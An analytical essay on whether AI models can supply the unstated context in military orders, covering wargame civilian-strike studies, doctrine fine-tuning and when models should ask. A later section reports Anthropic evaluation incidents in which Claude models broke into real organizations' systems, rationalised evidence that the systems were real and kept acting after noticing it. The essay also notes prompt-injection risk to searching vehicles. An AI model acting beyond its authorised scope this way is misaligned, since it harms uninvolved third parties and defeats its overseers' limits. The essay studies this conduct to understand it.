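Llama, Gemini and GPT-4o all struck civilian targets at least sometimes, and the strikes became more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall concludes that when an army chooses a model, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. The difference between Llama and Gemini in average number of civilian strikes supports him, but GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either of theirs.

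Still, the models had some grasp of the distinction. Each run had 252 actions (six nations taking three actions each over 14 turns), so choosing at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes and 42 dual-use strikes. Even Llama made fewer than four civilian strikes, about a fifth as many as its dual-use strikes. This fits the intermediate view better than the claim that models lack such norms, because a model that had not learned that hospitals are off limits would have hit them far more often.

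The civilian strikes were also concentrated in particular runs. Gemini made 27 in 5 of its 30 runs, and Llama made about 104 in 20 runs. Both averaged about five per affected run, so a run with one civilian strike usually had more. One possible reason is that all six nations received the summary of each turn, and a reported strike on a refugee camp may have made the next one look normal. Another is that some runs turned into more violent wars. Drinkall could separate these explanations by deleting civilian strikes from the summaries and checking whether the later strikes disappeared.

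He also set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East to look for regional bias. He found no significant effect on civilian strikes. But Gemini hit 1.82 times as many dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. Llama also hit more dual-use targets in Eastern Europe. With only ten runs per model and region, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias in the other comparisons.

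Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the options are strikes may have encouraged aggression. He tested three models without adapting them for military use, and all three have successors. He did not test human players, so nobody knows how often officers given the same options would have chosen the power station or the hospital.

### Comparisons with people, and the limits of simulation

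A model's choices in a wargame are hard to judge without knowing what experienced officers would do in the same position. In the War College exercise of 1 July, which offers a rough comparison, the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But this compares a first draft with a proposal the students had worked on until the end of the exercise. A fair comparison would give officers and models the same information and time, have each play many times, and use blind judging. The judges should also rate officers against one another, since the company commanders in Shattuck's field experiment matched their superiors' intent well only about a third of the time.

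Even a well-designed simulation contains only the context that its designers put into it. Drinkall's simulated crises don't include shops, so nobody in them can notice that the shops have closed early. As he points out, his study also leaves out random events and uncertain information. In the vehicle arena the opponents follow a fixed method, and in the simulated crises every nation runs on the same model. A real enemy would have months to study how a fleet reacts and would look for a cue that makes it stop. Failures in simulation are therefore more informative than successes. A model may win in a small arena without ever having faced anyone who was trying to fool it, but one that overlooks a resource limit in a classroom will probably overlook some in the field.

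Very little field evidence is public. No published trial has measured how often a language model did what the commander wanted when soldiers gave it incomplete orders during an operation. Primordial's account of its drone tests is a company's description of its own product. A paper published by Scale AI, which has an interest in selling more such systems, describes experiments with AI in wargaming as fragmented and says they produce "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchases.

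The best-known operational example is in targeting. Pfaff cites a 2024 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that AI had enabled a fire support cell of 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to do work that took significantly more people during the Iraq War. Pfaff, who watched the corps experiment for four years, believes the change went well beyond speed. The reduction in staff mostly reflects sorting sensor data and matching patterns, which are puzzles in his sense. It doesn't show whether a model understood what a commander had left unsaid. Armed forces may have better evidence in classified files, which outsiders can't assess.

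### Faster planning and shared understanding

Officers who expect models to ease planning and officers who warn against them both accept that a model can draft plans and summarize reports quickly. They disagree about what a staff loses when it no longer does this work itself.

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army officer Richard Farnell distinguishes knowing what is happening from agreeing on what it means and how to respond. People with different assumptions will draw different conclusions from the same data. He gives the example of an enemy who closes the sea around an island chain for three days. Before anyone asks a model for options, the commanders have to settle the political aims and the acceptable risk of escalation. Otherwise, the model may produce a sound plan that reflects one service's habits, and the other services may misread it. Farnell warns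 that a badly framed system can steer its users away from the commander's intent. He presents no trial data, but there was a small example of what he fears in the July game at the War College, where a player deferred to a plan the team knew was flawed.

Wilcox and Pfaff make a related point with Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Officers who have argued over a plan for two days know why it avoids the coast road, and can improvise when the radio fails. If a model writes the plan in two minutes, they may know that it avoids the road but not why. On this argument, even a model that had absorbed all the relevant commonsense context could leave the people who work with it with less of that context than if they had done the planning themselves.

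Pfaff's later monograph is more optimistic. He expects machines to do more of the sorting and to suggest explanations, while people spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. He is careful about trust, because nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work. Even afterwards, a failed plan may have been the best available, and a successful one may have rested on a chance correlation. He therefore proposes to judge people and machines together by how well they represent the situation, support sound inferences and improve with feedback.

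Which side is right depends on whether officers learn the context by assembling a picture of the situation or by arguing about what it means. If they learn it by arguing, they lose little when a model assembles the picture, and they may gain time. An experiment could settle this better than more essays. Two groups of staffs would prepare the same operation, one group with a model and one without. The organizers would then cut communications, change the situation and have each commander judge, as in Shattuck's study, whether the subordinates' responses matched the commander's intent.

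## Supplying missing context at the time of use, and noticing its absence

Gaps in a model's training matter less if people can fill them when they use the model. Nobody could have trained the water vehicle on Second Platoon's move at noon, but the sergeant can mention the move in his order. This works only if he realizes that the vehicle doesn't have this information. Otherwise, the vehicle has to detect that something is missing.

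### Ways to add context

A language model gives each possible next word y a probability that depends on its input x and its parameters θ:

p(y | x, θ)

Denning and Arquilla's objection that a trained network is fixed applies to its parameters, θ. People can still change the answer by changing the input, x, and with more time they can also change θ.

In-context learning changes only the model's input, x. A message about a platoon's new position takes effect within seconds, but the effect is temporary. Freestone gives the example of a user who tells a model what certain terms mean. When the session ends, the model loses the definitions.

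Retrieval also changes x, but a search program chooses what to add. It typically compares the request with a store of documents and puts the most similar passages into the model's input. An army can update the store every hour without changing the model. The weak point is the comparison, which can miss relevant passages. For example, a request to deliver water doesn't look much like an engineer's report on a cracked culvert, even if the damage determines which road is usable.

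Fine-tuning, which changes θ by training the model further on narrower material, is much slower. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, spent 26 hours training the latest version of TRACLM, a small US Army model, or about 72 hours including preparation of its training questions. Denning and Arquilla are therefore right that retraining can't keep up with changes such as a platoon moving at noon. Fine-tuning suits knowledge that changes slowly, such as abbreviations and doctrine.

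### Fine-tuning on doctrine

TRACLM began with a problem of missing context. In October 2022, the Army's Research and Analysis Center used an early open model to summarize documents from a large experiment, and the summaries got worse when the text was full of Army jargon. The center then collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications and trained three generations of models on them. For the third generation, a larger model turned the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers.

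The table shows scores on 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point courses and Army staff training.

| Model | Trained further on Army publications | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRACLM v1 | yes | 31.5 |
| TRACLM v2 | yes | 57.7 |
| TRACLM v3 | yes | 69.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | no | 60.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | no | 70.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | no | 72.9 |

Each generation of TRACLM also started from a better general model, so the rise from 31.5 to 69.9 per cent isn't all due to training on doctrine. The third started from Mistral 7B, whose general-purpose version scored 60.8 per cent, which suggests that the Army material added up to nine points. Llama 3, a newer general model, scored three points higher than TRACLM without the added Army material. That is a difference of only about 17 questions, and some of the test questions may have been in Llama 3's training data, because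 the staff college questions came from study guides on the internet. The Army publications were online too, so this result is compatible with the view that models absorb such material in pretraining.

Fine-tuning did help in other ways. TRACLM v3 scored 85.6 per cent at judging whether one sentence of military text follows another, against 59.5 per cent for Llama 3. When Ruiz and Sell asked about "Class III" and "Class V" supplies, TRACLM correctly took them to be fuel and ammunition, while a comparable general model took them to be consumables and repair parts. A sergeant would use these terms without explaining them, so a vehicle that misinterpreted them could load spare parts instead of ammunition.

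FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for a newer model in *EdgeRunner 20B*. Their company, EdgeRunner AI, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million military questions and answers, and says the resulting model "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 on most of the company's military tests. The model is small enough to run on local hardware, so it keeps working when an enemy cuts the network.

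EdgeRunner compared its model with GPT-5 on four sets of questions, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Its model was significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The test found no significant difference in the other seven. In one of these, on 142 questions about cyber operations, EdgeRunner's model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, but the set was too small for the difference to be significant. That was the only set people wrote without help from AI. The company generated the other three with a modified version of the process that had produced its training data, although officers checked the questions. All five significant differences were on those three sets.

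FitzGerald and colleagues aimed for "knowledge injection, rather than reasoning improvements". Their results got worse when they added examples of written-out reasoning to the training data. This kind of fine-tuning therefore addresses missing facts, and it may do little for a model that has the facts but doesn't use them. Both projects also tested knowledge found in official publications, but the water order depends on things a sergeant would never think to publish.

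### Someone has to know what to add

The sergeant could add the platoon's move, the trailer behind the cookhouse and the reason for the deadline. To decide what else to include, he has to imagine what a reader without his background would get wrong. People find this hard, as the curse of knowledge suggests. The frame problem, in the sense of working out what is relevant, still has to be solved, now by the person who writes the prompt.

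He can't avoid it by including everything. An order that listed every norm and every fact about the valley would repeat Lenat's attempt to write down common sense by hand, and writing it would take him longer than driving the water himself. Extra material can also do harm, as the irrelevant figures in SaliTrap and Jo's long prompt did.

Retrieval leaves part of this work to the user. In the interface that FitzGerald and colleagues show, the user selects a document and then asks a question about it. A user who knows which document contains the answer has already done most of the selecting.

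A model that searches for information itself relieves the user of that step. It could look up every bridge on a route before a trip, or check whether a unit has reported a new position. But it will search for a bridge's weight limit only if something leads it to treat the bridge as relevant. An engineer can require these checks, which works well for bridges and positions, but then someone has again written down what the model should check. Someone would have written a rule about shuttered shops only if they already knew what the shutters might mean.

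Searching also exposes the model to prompt injection by whoever controls the sources. For example, a vehicle that checks local reports of road closures could end up on the road the enemy wants it to take. Freestone adds that an adversary can edit public web pages that developers may later use for training.

### When to ask

When a search fails or seems unsafe, the vehicle can ask the sergeant. Whether it should depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how bad the mistake would be and how much the question costs. If p is the probability that its best guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess and c the cost of asking, it should ask when

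c < (1 − p) × L

Suppose the vehicle is 90 per cent likely to have identified the right trailer, and taking the wrong one would waste three hours. The expected loss from guessing is 18 minutes, so a two-minute radio call is worthwhile. If the radio is dead and driving back to ask would take 40 minutes, the vehicle should go with its guess. If a mistake could kill someone, the loss is so large that stopping may be the better choice even when nobody can answer.

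The rule works only if p is accurate. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. An overconfident model that put p at 99 per cent in the first case would calculate an expected loss of 1.8 minutes and skip the two-minute call. The models tested on DominoBench were overconfident, so a vehicle that relied on one of them would probably ask too rarely.

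Calibration concerns questions the model has already framed. The model also has to recognize when its input isn't enough to answer a question, and the PhysVista results showed that newer models aren't always better at this.

The way researchers score tests may be part of the reason. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess earns p points on average, so a model never gains by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, guessing pays only when

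p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Training a model to do well under the first rule trains it to guess.

*WARBENCH* (2026), a military benchmark, has a useful design for studying missing information. It gives nine models 136 scenarios in full, then repeats them under degraded conditions with the same parts masked for every model, which shows how much a decision depends on what is missing. The scoring severely penalizes a model that uses its whole text allowance on disclaimers without reaching a tactical decision. That penalty makes sense in combat, but a model that asks for a grid reference it needs hasn't reached a decision either. A test of context should score such questions separately.

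Simply counting questions would reward a model that asks about everything. As with CORE-100, researchers could use pairs of orders that differ only in whether they include the deciding fact, and measure

P(asks | fact missing) − P(asks | fact supplied)

A model that always asks for missing context would score zero, and so would one that never asks. Researchers could then make each question use up some of the model's time, and finally remove its ability to ask to see what it does alone.

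Asking can also take longer when many others are asking, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut. And the answer can be wrong, as the remote assistant's was about the school bus in Austin. The water vehicle can ask most easily at the supply point, before it leaves. To do that, the model has to foresee that the platoon might have moved or the bridge might be down, and ask what to do in either case.

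### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what can happen when the context supplied to a model is wrong. In a standard exercise, Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organization's computers. According to the prompts, the setting was a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, and they broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

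The prompts also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise, presumably because their writers thought nothing else was within reach. A limit such as "leave uninvolved companies alone" is a good example of implicit intent. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

The three models in the July account took their setting to be different things:

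- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional one and was reachable.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early signs of the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation and interpreted later signs accordingly.
- An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped.

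The research model searched for the missing context, as it should have, and most of what it found pointed to the right answer, but it still drew the wrong conclusion at first. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode for a longer assessment in September, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

In its September assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. In July it had said that the models acted on a false belief, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It now says it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

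Most of the new evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions, described it as simulated in 72 per cent, and didn't address the question in the rest. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model didn't have to address it. It would also help to know how often the copies mistake simulated output for real. Even so, the large gap suggests that Mythos 5 could recognize a real system but mostly didn't while working on the task.

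Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility up to 88 per cent of the time. This fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th of nearly 1,900 actions and later to almost zero. The evidence that the systems were real kept growing, so a calibrated model would have acknowledged the possibility more often. The figure jumped to about 40 per cent after one of the times software condensed the earlier record to save space. The model's answers about its setting therefore depended partly on how much of its own history was still in its input.

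Noticing the evidence wasn't enough to change what the model did. When Anthropic edited one step to make the systems look more real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still acted against outside systems about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. Only a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking the harmful step by its original route. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with SaliTrap, where models could name a problem and then comply anyway.

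In another experiment, Anthropic measured how long supplied context keeps its effect. It inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how far the reminder appeared before the model's next action.

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 40 |
| No reminder | 0 |

The percentages are consistent with 20 reruns per row, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the drop after the first turn is hard to dismiss. The reruns also began near points where the model had acted harmfully, and a reminder might last longer in a run that hadn't yet gone wrong. A limit in a commander's morning order may therefore have little effect by the afternoon. Software could repeat the limit before every consequential action, but only if someone had thought to write it down.

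The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, and says that the model acted as instructed "on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence". Both points are fair, because people supplied the premise and a model that handled context well would have dropped it. But a false statement about internet access can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

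In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real setting for a simulated one. Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic. The research organization METR has agreed to investigate independently, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, its report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic is about a different subject.

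### Freestone's safeguards

Freestone recommends safeguards for the Australian Army, several of which deal with missing context. He is frank about their drawbacks. His views are not official Army policy.

| Safeguard | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only prompts in a fixed format | Less ambiguity | Users can't write in plain language and have to learn the format |
| Make the model restate the user's intent before acting (back briefing) | Exposes misunderstandings | Slower work, and the system may refuse some legitimate requests |
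| Fine-tune on vetted military data | Better grasp of jargon and institutional norms | The model needs more data, some of it sensitive |
| Freeze the model and restrict its memory | More predictable output | The model adapts less to its users and their situation |

A fixed format might have helped in Anthropic's tests, because a required field for the systems in scope would have made the writers state the limit they had left out. It would help the sergeant less, because a form covers only what its designer foresaw, and no form would have a field for shuttered shops.

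Back briefing is more promising for the water run. If the vehicle replies, "I will take the bottles next to the cookhouse to the ridge, and turn back if I can't arrive before dark," the sergeant can correct two mistakes in ten seconds. The reply reveals assumptions he didn't know he had to state, making it easier to know what to add. But it covers only what is in the vehicle's plan when it leaves. It also can't guarantee, as Freestone says, that the system will carry out the intent it has restated.

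Freezing a model is harder to reconcile with its need for context. Freestone notes that developers could even prevent a model from learning within a session, which would make its output more predictable. A vehicle running such a model might be unable to use the message that Second Platoon had moved. He also opposes continual learning until better safety measures exist, partly because a model that learns new material can rapidly forget old material. He would ban communication between agents to stop malicious prompts from spreading, but the ban would also prevent a vehicle that found the bridge down from warning the next one directly.

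His strictest rules would limit language models to low-stakes office work and require a person to approve any output that leads to action outside the system. The approval rule fails when communications are down. The vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' fictional story would have waited at the fallen tree, with the unconscious soldier on board, until somebody approved the detour. He would presumably reply that an army shouldn't give such a job to a machine that takes its orders in plain language.
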